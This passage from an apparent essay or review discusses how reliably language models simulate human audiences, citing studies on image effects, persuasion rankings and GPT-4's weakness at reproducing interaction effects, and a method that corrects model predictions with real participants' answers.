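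*Images Amplify Misinformation Sharing in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that adding an image made four models more likely to share news, and for three of them the effect was larger when the news was false. But sharing news isn't the same as believing it, and even if models and people have a similar bias, its size may differ. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) found that using a different model to simulate the listener changed which AI persuaders seemed best. Two developers could therefore rank the same summary tools differently because they used different simulated viewers.

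Simulations also do badly on interactions, where one cause changes the effect of another. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites work in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of the main effects in published psychology experiments, but only 46% to 63% of the interactions. GPT-4 also often exaggerated effects and found some where the original studies had found none. Whether pictures matter more in a story is a question about an interaction, the kind of question that simulations answer least reliably and that is most expensive to study with human participants.

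None of these studies tested a narrated, illustrated summary. Until someone does, a simulated audience is best for early drafts, where a false alarm does little harm. Van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, suggest another use, combining a model's predictions with answers from real people. In one such method, the model predicts the answers of the real participants and of many simulated ones. Researchers then measure its average error on the real participants and correct the whole estimate by that amount. This lets them use fewer people if the model predicts well. Otherwise they have wasted some computing time, but the real answers still correct for the model's average error.
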